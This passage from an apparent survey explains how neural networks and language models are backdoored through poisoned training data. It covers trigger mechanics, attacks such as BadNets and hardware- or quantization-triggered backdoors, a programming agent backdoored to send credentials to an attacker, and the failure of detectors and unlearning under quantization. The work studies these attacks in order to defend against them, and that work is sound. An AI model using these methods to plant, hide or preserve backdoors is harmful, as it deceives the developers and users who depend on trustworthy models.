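The minimum is at θ = r, where the loss on clean data is r²/2 instead of 0. Doubling the poisoned share quadruples the damage, but a very small share does almost no damage. In the training runs of Halder and colleagues, the exponent relating damage to the poisoned share was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. They suspect that rare but informative examples are responsible.

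The share of poisoned examples matters in this calculation because clean and poisoned examples affect the same weight, so adding clean data moves θ back towards 0. An attacker can avoid this effect by using a feature that never appears in clean data.

### How a backdoor forms

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Someone has to plant it during training, and the trigger has to reach the model later.

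If the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs has one more input, t, with weight v, its score becomes w·x + v·t. The input t is 0 in every clean example. The attacker adds training examples in which t is 1 and the label is "person", regardless of the other inputs. A clean example changes v by α · (y − p) · 0 = 0, so only the poisoned examples change v, and they always increase it. The weight v can grow to, say, 5 without changing any clean prediction. When the attacker later sets t to 1, the score rises by 5, more than nine times the standard deviation of ordinary scores (0.53), and the classifier labels practically any input "person". The poisoned examples also change the ordinary weights, but clean examples counteract those changes.

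This arithmetic suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. Suppose that v starts at 0, the step size is 1, the ordinary weights stay fixed, and the other inputs of each poisoned example give a score of 0. Then v reaches 2 after eight poisoned examples and 5 after about 150, whether the rest of the dataset contains a thousand clean examples or a billion. Real training could differ in two ways. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, shrinks v a little at every step, so a long run of clean data would gradually weaken the backdoor. Clean inputs may also partly activate the neurons that respond to the trigger, in which case clean examples would change the same weights.

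The attack goes back to *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). For handwritten digits, their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the clean images, so the trigger corresponds closely to t. They added the pixel to copies of some training images, gave the copies false labels and trained an ordinary network on the mixture. They tried all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on clean images, and at most 0.09% of the images with the pixel did not get the attacker's label. Some filters in the network's first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

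Gu and colleagues then trained a detector of American road signs to read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The table shows their results for three stickers.

| Sticker | Stop signs read as speed limits | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
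| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The averages look almost normal, but the network trained with the bomb sticker lost 12 points of accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, which a careful buyer might notice. The yellow square also worked outside the dataset, in a single photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

The attacker in Gu's study ran the whole training process, as a dishonest contractor might, and poisoned a large part of the data. The attack still worked when the altered images made up 10% of the training set. Someone who can only publish web pages controls a far smaller share of a language model's training data.

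### How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether more clean data would protect larger models. They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, giving each about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual data, and used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models.

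| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Success was measured by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this gave no visible protection against the attack.

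Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The step size mattered much more and, as in the linear example, larger steps reduced the number of poisoned examples needed. With 1,000 examples in total, the attack needed 90 poisoned ones at the smallest step size and 20 at a step size 16 times larger.

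The experiments tested only simple behaviours, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and do not show that 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly's team measured the main attack straight after pretraining and did not test whether backdoors last through the realistic further training that turns a model into a product.

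Later work suggests that they would not. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model secretly call a software tool. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they were 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The number again mattered more than the share, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Clean examples did teach the model to behave normally without the trigger. In 31 of the 36 successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the model misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary prompts.

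Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent take a harmful action. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly's number, their largest model took that action on only 1.4% of prompts with the trigger, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. This result comes from a single run, and the model had further clean training before the test, so it is not exactly comparable with Souly's figure. With many more poisoned documents, the attack worked better on larger models, although all sizes saw the same amount of data.

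Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers tried to make a model answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. After training on 30,000 examples, the model did so 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were poisoned, but never when all of them were. The linear example does not predict this. A developer who trained a model only on the suspicious examples could wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

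### Memorised training records

A network memorises a training record if its weights hold enough of the record to reproduce it. This can happen without an attacker during training, though someone has to query the model to extract the record. The mechanism resembles a backdoor. If one record contains an unusual name, few other examples change the weights that respond to that name, so training can adjust those weights to store the text that follows the name.

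*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word. They did not have to get around either model's safeguards. Both models now have successors. A famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, whole or in quotations, so these figures are weak evidence of how much could be recovered from a private letter that appears once. They do show that a commercial model's weights can contain most of a book, and copying those weights to another device copies the text as well.

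### Is adversarial sensitivity learned from the data?

In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) argue that shortcuts and adversarial examples have a common cause, because in both cases the network has learned a relationship other than the intended one. They do not measure this, but a small calculation shows how ordinary data could teach a network such a relationship.

Suppose one input averages +2 in the first class and −2 in the second, and 1,000 others average +0.1 and −0.1. Each input also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can change each input by 0.2.

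| Inputs the classifier uses | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The strong one only | 97.7% | 96.4% |
| All of them, weighted for best accuracy | 99.99% | 4% |

Nobody has tampered with these data, and every input helps to predict the class. The classifier becomes fragile because training rewards accuracy on clean examples, and using the weak inputs increases that accuracy. More data of the same kind would not help, since the second classifier is already the most accurate one possible. If the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied in images are like the weak inputs, they resemble the ink marks that every accurate network has to use.

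Changing the training data changes a network's sensitivity, as Ilyas's training set of robust features showed. Adversarial training is less clear evidence about data because it attacks the network as it learns, which changes the training objective as well as the examples.

However, the training data do not fully determine a network's weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. Two such networks with different random layers can learn from the same data and have the same test error. A small shift of the inputs, chosen to harm one of them, roughly tripled its error and barely affected the other. Each network was vulnerable to shifts in a particular direction, which depended on its random first layer.

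Most of Ravikumar's PGD examples transferred between copies of a network trained from different seeds, which would rarely happen if real networks were as described above. Most of the weakness there must therefore come from something the copies shared, which could be the data or the network's design. Mamede's comparison of deepfake detectors points to both.

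## Do backdoors and memorised data survive compression and further training?

Engineers often compress a network or train it further before they deploy it. Backdoors mostly survive quantization, while pruning and further training weaken some backdoors greatly and others hardly at all. Memorised text survives too, and quantization can bring back text that a developer had trained a model to forget.

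### Why rounding spares a strong trigger

In the linear backdoor example, poisoned training data gave the trigger input t a weight of 5, while the 1,000 ordinary weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose a chip rounds all these weights to 8 bits by the same rule as before. The largest weight is now 5, so the permitted weights are 5/127, or about 0.04, apart. The trigger's weight lies exactly on this grid and stays at 5. The ordinary weights move to the nearest permitted value, which typically shifts a clean score by

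0.04 × √1,000 / 6 ≈ 0.2

Clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.53, so an error of this size changes about one clean answer in eight. It makes almost no difference when the trigger is present, because the trigger adds 5 to the score. At 4 bits the permitted weights would be about 0.7 apart, so every ordinary weight would round to zero and the classifier would respond only to the trigger.

Engineers limit this damage by giving each row or block of weights its own scale, and a backdoor in a deep network usually involves many weights rather than the example's one. The example's large margin does carry over to deep networks, because training keeps raising the score of the attacker's chosen answer until the loss is small. A score of 5 already gives that answer a probability of 99.3%, and rounding errors must erase the whole margin to change the result. Adversarial examples that barely cross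 the decision boundary, such as DeepFool's, have almost no margin.

Whether pruning removes a backdoor depends on how an engineer chooses what to remove. The trigger's weight is removed last if the engineer starts with the smallest weights, but first if the engineer starts with whatever is inactive on clean data, because t is always 0 there and removing the weight changes no clean answer.

For the same reason, further training on clean data doesn't change the trigger's weight, except slowly through weight decay. Training on the trigger with correct labels lowers the weight much faster, but a defender seldom knows the trigger. Under the assumptions used earlier, about 150 poisoned examples raised the weight to 5, but six examples with the trigger and the label "not a person" bring it below zero. The classifier gives the wrong label high confidence on these examples, so each one causes a large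 correction.

Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one's outputs, should remove this backdoor if the training uses only clean inputs. Those inputs all have t = 0, so they give the small network no examples of the backdoor response to imitate. Removal is less certain in a deep network, where clean inputs may partly activate the trigger's neurons.

### Detectors on quantized networks

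Companies that download a network may scan it for backdoors before using it. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested whether such scans still work after quantization. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. In each training set, 10% of the images had a small white square in the corner and the attacker's label. They then ran five published detectors on both networks at three precisions.

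| Images | Precision | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Detectors that found the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | 1 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | 0 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 52.7% | 91.0% | 0 of 5 |
| GTSRB | 32 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | 1 of 5 |
| GTSRB | 8 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | 0 of 5 |
| GTSRB | 4 bits | 95.6% | 99.3% | 1 of 5 |

Pandey and Ye report that 8-bit quantization cut the backdoor detection rate from 20% to zero, or from two detections in ten tests to none. Both detections came from Neural Cleanse. The other four detectors missed the backdoor even at full precision, perhaps because the researchers left them on standard settings.

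Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the network put any image in that class. A backdoor makes it easier to push images into the attacker's class, so the pattern for that class should be unusually small. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the pattern for the attacker's class had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1 across the classes. At 8 bits, the size was 27.9 for every class, so the attacker's class did not stand out.

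The identical values look like the result of a search that never left its starting point, as would happen if the 8-bit version supplied no gradient. Pandey and Ye's explanation, that rounding distorted the search until all classes reached the same poor solution, seems less likely. In their 4-bit test, they rounded the weights but did the arithmetic in floating point, which keeps gradients available. Neural Cleanse then found the backdoor in the traffic-sign network again. The 8-bit failure is therefore probably gradient masking that hinders the defender instead of the attacker. If so, converting the 8-bit weights back to floating point and scanning that copy might solve the problem. Pandey and Ye recommend scanning before quantization, but this would miss a backdoor that appears only after compression.

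The 8-bit figures are also weak evidence that backdoors survive. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which normally converts fully connected and recurrent layers but not convolutional ones. ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer, which holds 5,120 of the CIFAR-10 network's roughly 11 million weights. Pandey and Ye do not say which layers they converted, but the identical scores at 32 and 8 bits are consistent with converting only that layer.

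The 4-bit test is better because it rounded the weights of every convolutional and fully connected layer. The traffic-sign network kept both its accuracy and its backdoor. On CIFAR-10, rounding reduced accuracy on clean images far more than it weakened the backdoor, as in the linear example. Some of the 91% may be ordinary mistakes, because such a damaged network may also give the attacker's label to images without the trigger. Pandey and Ye do not report how often this happened.

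### Compressing a language model

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared several treatments on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. They planted backdoors that made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The table gives the attack success rate on 99 harmful requests with the trigger.

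| Trigger | Untreated | 4-bit quantization | Half the adapter pruned | Further training on refusals | Dummy backdoor removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 83% | 75% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 92% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 69% | 71% | 24% | 2% |

Quantization changed the outcome for at most nine of 99 requests. Pruning also had little effect, but the researchers removed only the smallest half of the adapter's weights, so the test is weak evidence about pruning a whole model.

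Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and tried five ways of pruning whole models. They expected backdoors to occupy a small part of the network and general ability to be spread more widely, so pruning should destroy the backdoor first. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

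The result depended on the planted behaviour. Removing half of the attention heads (components that relate words to one another) cut the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the other main layers cut it to about 7%. MMLU scores fell from 58% to between 43% and 45%. The success rate of backdoors that make the model's tone strongly negative fell from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss on MMLU.

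The pruned models lost about 40% to 45% of their above-chance MMLU performance. The refusal backdoors lost half to two thirds of their effect and the tone backdoors lost 43%, so only the refusal backdoors faded faster than general ability. The scoring may explain part of that difference. A refusal attack counts as successful only if the model writes the harmful content, which takes much more skill than changing tone, and a damaged model may be unable to do it.

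At 90% pruning, the tone backdoors' success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to chance. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the backdoors persist and sometimes grow stronger. The increase could also be a measurement error, because another language model judged the tone and may have classified garbled text as negative. The rate of negative classifications for prompts without the trigger, at the same level of pruning, would help settle this.

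### What further training removes

Further training had the least predictable effect in Iwahana's experiment. The researchers trained the model to refuse harmful requests that did not contain the trigger. This cut the success rate of the sentence-structure backdoor from 78% to 24% but barely affected the Shakespearean one. The random-string backdoor's success rate fell to 58%, although the linear example suggests it should survive best, since ordinary requests never contain the string. Whether a backdoor survives evidently depends on more than how rare its trigger is in clean data.

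The dummy backdoor in the last column works without the defender knowing the attacker's trigger. Iwahana and colleagues planted a second backdoor with a trigger they had chosen, then trained the model to refuse when that trigger appeared. This also removed most of the unknown backdoor's effect. Different triggers for the same behaviour changed the model's internal values in similar directions, so unlearning the response to one probably weakened the response to the other. The defender still has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker planted, because a dummy backdoor for a different behaviour did not work reliably. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who prepare for it.

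Agent developers often train a model made by someone else in two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate records of completed tasks. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) follows a backdoor in programming agents through both stages, with clean training data from the developer. The backdoor made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker when the code contained a particular comment.

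The backdoor worked every time before supervised fine-tuning, but only 8%, 20% and 7% of the time afterwards in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. The linear example predicts that the backdoor would not weaken, so training on clean examples must have changed weights that the backdoor depended on. More fine-tuning on the same data further weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

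Reinforcement learning then made almost no difference, leaving the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. The training may have been too short, or the reward may not have trained the model to change its response to the comment, because it depended only on the programming task. When the comment appeared at the first possible point in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the rise could be chance. According to Zhan and colleagues, *Sleeper Agents* (2024) and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) also describe backdoors that survived reinforcement learning.

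A developer who tests such an agent on ordinary tasks would not notice the remaining backdoor, because none of the 100 test cases without the comment produced the harmful command. A 7% success rate is still serious for an agent that handles credentials and may encounter the comment many times.

### Text that returns after unlearning

Memorised text also survives rounding. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model trained on the Harry Potter novels by giving it the start of a passage and comparing its continuation with the real text. The overlap was 99.8 out of 100 at full precision, 99.0 at 8 bits and 85.3 at 4 bits.

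A developer may have to remove such text, for instance because European privacy law lets people ask for their personal data to be deleted. Training a new model without the text is usually too expensive, so developers use unlearning, which is brief further training meant to erase it. Zhang and colleagues studied two methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the text to be forgotten. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as a bad answer and makes it less likely than it was in the original model.

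Either method can ruin a model, so developers also protect the knowledge they want to keep. They may continue ordinary training on other text ("training" in the table), or penalise the model when its predictions on that text move away from the original model's ("matching"). The table shows the overlap with the novels.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
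| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, matching | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, matching | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Three of the four unlearned models reproduced most of the text again at 4 bits. The results at 8 bits were close to those at full precision. Zhang and colleagues also tried GPTQ and AWQ, 4-bit methods that are more elaborate than simple rounding, on a model trained on BBC news articles, and they brought back about as much text as rounding did.

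Zhang and colleagues report that, across unlearning methods with a safeguard, models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The second figure seems to use the quantized original model as its baseline. For gradient ascent with matching, they report 89%, which is 75.6 divided by 85.3. Dividing by the full-precision original's 99.8 would give 76%, so the rise is large with either baseline.

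### Why small changes vanish in rounding

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight is 200, so the permitted values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. At 4 bits, every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to zero. Unlearning uses very small training steps to protect the model's other abilities, so most weights stay within the interval where they began. Rounding then gives them the same values it would give the original model's weights, and the model can produce the forgotten text again.

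The scores for knowledge the models were supposed to keep support this account. Before quantization, the four unlearned models in the table scored from 33.7 to 58.6 on questions about related material. At 4 bits they scored from 50.4 to 53.2, close to the quantized original's 50.5. Quantization had reversed much of the damage unlearning did to this knowledge, as well as the intended forgetting.

But a few weights always lie near the edge of an interval, and rounding enlarges their changes. Suppose unlearning moves each of the linear classifier's 1,000 weights by 0.0001. At 4 bits the gap is 0.0143, so about seven weights cross into a new interval, and each of those moves by 0.0143. On average, the total change is the same as before rounding, so a linear score would keep the average effect of unlearning. Something else must make forgetting so fragile in a deep network.

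Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, propose that unlearning works only in a very small region around the final weights. Let L be a loss that is high when the model still remembers the text, and let e be the list of rounding errors. Then

L(W + e) ≈ L(W) + g·e + ½ eᵀHe

where W is the weights, g is the gradient and H describes how sharply the loss curves. Positive and negative errors mostly cancel in the term g·e. They do not cancel in the last term if the loss curves upwards, because that term depends on the squares of the errors. Its average size grows with the square of the gap between permitted weights. The gap is 16 times as wide at 4 bits as at 8, so the term is 256 times as large, which could explain why 8-bit rounding does so little.

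Wang and colleagues plotted the loss around one unlearned model along two random directions and found that it rose much more steeply for the forgotten text than for the retained text. This is limited evidence, but the idea fits well with Zhang's. In the linear example, 4-bit rounding typically moves a weight about 40 times as far as unlearning did, which can easily carry the model out of a small region where it has forgotten the text and into a much larger one where it behaves like the original.

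### Replies and attempted fixes

How often forgotten text returns is less certain. Wang and colleagues report that verbatim recall of the news articles rose from 13% to 54% of the original model's level. The scores behind these figures match Zhang's to the decimal, so they do not confirm the effect independently.

New measurements in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, by Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), show almost no return of unlearned text after quantisation. After gradient ascent on all the weights of Llama-2-7B, with either safeguard, the overlap with the novels was 0.00 at both full precision and 4 bits. With NPO and a safeguard, the overlap was above 50 at full precision, so the model had forgotten little that could return, and the overlap fell to about 40 at 4 bits. Abitante and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as consistent with Zhang's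 theory. The contrast suggests that recovery depends on the model and the unlearning settings.

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) did find recovery when they trained only an adapter to unlearn the facts and then rounded the adapter. After unlearning by gradient ascent, rounding to 4 bits raised accuracy on the forgotten facts from 0.028 to 0.262. They found no such recovery when they merged the adapter into the model before rounding to NF4, a common 4-bit format.

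Khan and Sohel also conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but their data do not support this. Accuracy on the forgotten facts was 0.000 at 8 bits for every method, including three that had never made the model forget. One of those three scored 0.636 at full precision and 0.613 at 4 bits, so the 8-bit version was probably broken. It used a single scale for all the weights, so a few large weights may have caused most of the others to round to zero, as the trigger's weight did in the linear example at 4 bits.

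The proposed fixes try to make forgetting survive rounding, mostly by making larger or better-placed changes to the network. Zhang and colleagues update only the parts of the network most relevant to the forgotten text, in larger steps. Wang and colleagues choose layers that matter more for forgetting than for retained knowledge, and they round the most sensitive weights during unlearning so that the model adapts to the rounding. This table compares the two fixes on the news articles at 4 bits, where the unlearning method is gradient ascent with continued training on other text.

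| Model at 4 bits | Overlap with forgotten text | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Unlearned, no fix | 25.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Zhang's fix | 21.2 | 34.6 | 32.0 |
| Wang's fix | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |

Both fixes reduced knowledge of the forgotten articles to the level of a model that had never seen them, or lower. They also removed about a third of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Zhang and colleagues add that their method is very sensitive to its settings. In one 4-bit test on the novels, it reduced a score for general factual knowledge from 6.0 to zero and a score for truthfulness from 32.7 to 0.18.

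Abitante's fix is to unlearn through an adapter, which tolerates larger training steps, and to merge the adapter into the model before rounding. The best result came from using gradient ascent with matching on the novels. The 4-bit model then had an overlap of 0.14, could not answer any of the questions about the forgotten books, and kept more of its other knowledge than after unlearning without an adapter. The same method removed very little of the news articles at any precision.

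Khan and Sohel trained the model to forget at full precision and simulated 4-bit precision together. This kept accuracy on the forgotten facts below 0.05 at both precisions, but the model also forgot nearly everything else they tested. Accuracy on the facts it was meant to retain fell to about 0.045, compared with 0.521 after ordinary gradient ascent.

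## When does the platform decide whether an attack works?

The platform can change what a network does, as when forgotten text returns at 4 bits. Researchers have also built models that misread an image on one graphics card but not on another, and models that become harmful only when a user compresses them. These cases seem to contradict the claim that algorithmic weaknesses persist across platforms. One reply, which fits some of the cases well and others poorly, is that the platform only selects among several almost identical functions. On this view, the platform can change an answer only at a fragile point that training or tampering must have created, such as an input right next to a decision boundary.

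### Why chips disagree

Computers store floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with the 1, adding the first 0.004 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

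Graphics cards split large sums into groups, and different cards group the terms differently. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used a matrix multiplication to add up the squares of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but an Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 returned 0.99999905.

The two results differ by about 0.0000009. The attack in the earlier linear example shifts the score by 1.5, about 1.7 million times as much, so an attack that succeeds by any reasonable margin will work on both cards. If the linear classifier's scores also differed by 0.0000009 between cards, the cards would classify only about one ordinary input in 1.5 million differently.

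The gap matters when a score is almost exactly zero, or when someone relies on a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. An attacker can create a near-zero score by changing the weights so that the boundary passes right next to a chosen input, or by moving the input right next to the boundary.

### Backdoors that depend on the graphics card

Möller's team changed the weights. They imagined a company that downloads a model, checks it on one type of card and runs its product on another. The attacker wants the model to misclassify a particular image only on the product's card. If the company later tests that image on its development machine, the model will classify it correctly.

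The attack first adjusts the weights until the two highest class scores for the chosen image are almost tied. It then makes further tiny changes until the two cards assign the image to different classes. The researchers tested three ImageNet networks on five Nvidia set-ups from three generations of hardware: ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer (ViT). Two of the set-ups were A100 cards, one of them in a mode that divides the card between several users.

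The attack was run on 100 randomly chosen images for each pair of set-ups. Its average success was at least 94% for each network and set-up, except for ResNet-18 on the two A100s. On that network, the two A100s produced bit-for-bit identical results, so the attack could not work between them. This confirms that the attack needs a difference in the arithmetic. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones did not prevent the attack, although earlier work had suggested higher precision as a remedy.

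The attacker could also target a single card. Attacks designed to make the network wrong on one set-up and right on all the others succeeded 64% to 99% of the time, depending on the network and the card.

Two further results indicate how much of the backdoor lies in the weights. On the ViT, creating the near tie alone made the cards disagree in 56% of trials. Adding changes meant to influence the cards' rounding errors raised this to 96%. When the researchers changed only the network's first layer, which some pairs of cards compute identically, the success rate fell only from 96% to 95%. The attacker therefore doesn't need to tamper with the part of the network where the cards differ. The rounding differences already exist, and the altered weights make the network's output for one image sensitive to them.

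This backdoor affects only images the attacker chose in advance, whereas those in earlier sections respond to any input with the trigger. The attack's success rate stayed above 50% with up to four chosen images in one network, but the attack became ineffective with five, because each extra image needs its own near tie, which puts another constraint on the same weights.

The image also has to reach the network almost unchanged. Möller and colleagues measured added noise in units in the last place, the gap between one floating-point number and the next. The backdoors still worked with noise of up to about 1,000 units, but their success rate fell quickly beyond that. A thousand units is about 0.00006 for an input value just below 1, less than a fiftieth of one brightness step in an ordinary image. A new photograph of the same scene would differ by far more, so the attack is better suited to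 uploaded files than to camera input.

Changing how the product runs the network was a less reliable defence. Processing several images together changes the order of the sums. Depending on the network and cards, this left the attack's success rate near 100%, reduced it to about 50% or 20%, or almost eliminated it. The table shows how many of the backdoors still worked after two other changes, which were mixed precision (doing some of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers) and further training on clean images.

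| Change | ViT | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of further training | 5.98% | 0.34% | 0.00% |
| Three steps of further training | 0.62% | 0.22% | 0.00% |

A single training step changes the scores by much more than the cards' rounding does, so it usually breaks the tie. However, Möller and colleagues counted a backdoor as removed whenever both cards gave the same answer, even if both were wrong. After one step, the image may also still be so close to the boundary that a small change to it could alter the answer on every card.

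Compilers can cause similar disagreements on a single card, because they also reorder sums. According to Möller and colleagues, *Your Compiler Is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can exploit harmless compiler transformations to introduce malicious behaviour. If such a transformation only changes the rounding, the attacker still has to prepare the weights, as with the graphics cards. If an attacker has instead rewritten the compiler to insert new behaviour, the flaw is in the implementation, and compiling the same weights with an unmodified compiler removes it.

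### Inputs that fool only the compressed copy

An attacker who cannot change the weights can still change the input. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) looked for images that a compressed network misclassifies but the original classifies correctly. Companies often keep the original on a server and use it to investigate errors the compressed network makes on phones and cameras. If the original classifies the image correctly, an engineer may conclude that there was no attack.

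Hao's team made 8-bit versions of three ImageNet networks. Even without an attack, the original was right and the 8-bit version wrong, or the reverse, on 6.3% to 8.1% of images. Their method, DIVA (differential evasive attack), follows gradients as PGD does, but it lowers the compressed network's confidence in the correct label while keeping the original's confidence high. In one example, the original classified an altered picture of a pineapple correctly with 76.1% confidence, while the 8-bit version classified it as a cairn, a pile of stones, with 79.2% confidence.

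The table compares DIVA with PGD aimed at the 8-bit network alone. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 and started from images that the original and 8-bit networks both classified correctly.

| Attack | Fooled the 8-bit network | Fooled it without fooling the original |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.4% to 98.7% | 30.2% to 50.9% |
| DIVA | 95.1% to 97.0% | 92.3% to 97% |

The linear classifier shows why DIVA can succeed on nearly every image even though the two versions rarely disagree by chance. Rounding the classifier's weights to 8 bits typically shifts a score by 0.004, so the two versions' boundaries are about that far apart. Only about 0.3% of ordinary inputs fall between them. But an attacker who can shift the score by up to 1.5 can move almost any input to the boundary, and often stop in the gap where only the rounded version is wrong.

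Hao's networks disagreed far more often than 0.3% of the time, probably in part because the researchers trained the compressed versions further with simulated rounding, which changed the weights θ as well as the platform h. The further training may also be why between a third and a half of the PGD examples didn't fool the original.

To use DIVA, an attacker needs to know how the original network behaves, but doesn't necessarily need its weights. Hao and colleagues trained a full-precision imitation of the compressed network and used it in place of the original. The resulting images fooled the compressed network but not the original 71.1% to 96.2% of the time. When the attacker had to imitate both networks, the rate fell to between 30.3% and 77.2%. DIVA also succeeded against pruned networks 98% to 100% of the time when the attacker had access to both the original and pruned versions.

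Adversarial training made the attack much harder. On a ResNet-50 trained this way, DIVA fooled the compressed version but not the original about 21% of the time at the best setting Hao and colleagues found. This makes sense if the attacker has to move the image to a decision boundary before exploiting the small difference between the two networks.

In this case the weakness came from ordinary training, not from tampering with the weights. Training left almost every image close to a decision boundary, and compression determined which side a particular altered image fell on. PGD can find other images that fool the original model, so an image that fools only the phone's model does not show that the original is safe.

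### Models that change when someone quantizes them

Chance differences between a network and its quantized copy are usually small, but a dishonest supplier can make the differences much larger. Developers normally use quantization-aware training to make a network behave the same after rounding. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) used it to train networks that behave normally at full precision and badly after rounding. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

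| Network | Weights | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Honest | 93.6% | 93.6% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Tampered | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| VGG16 | Honest | 84.5% | 84.7% | 71.0% |
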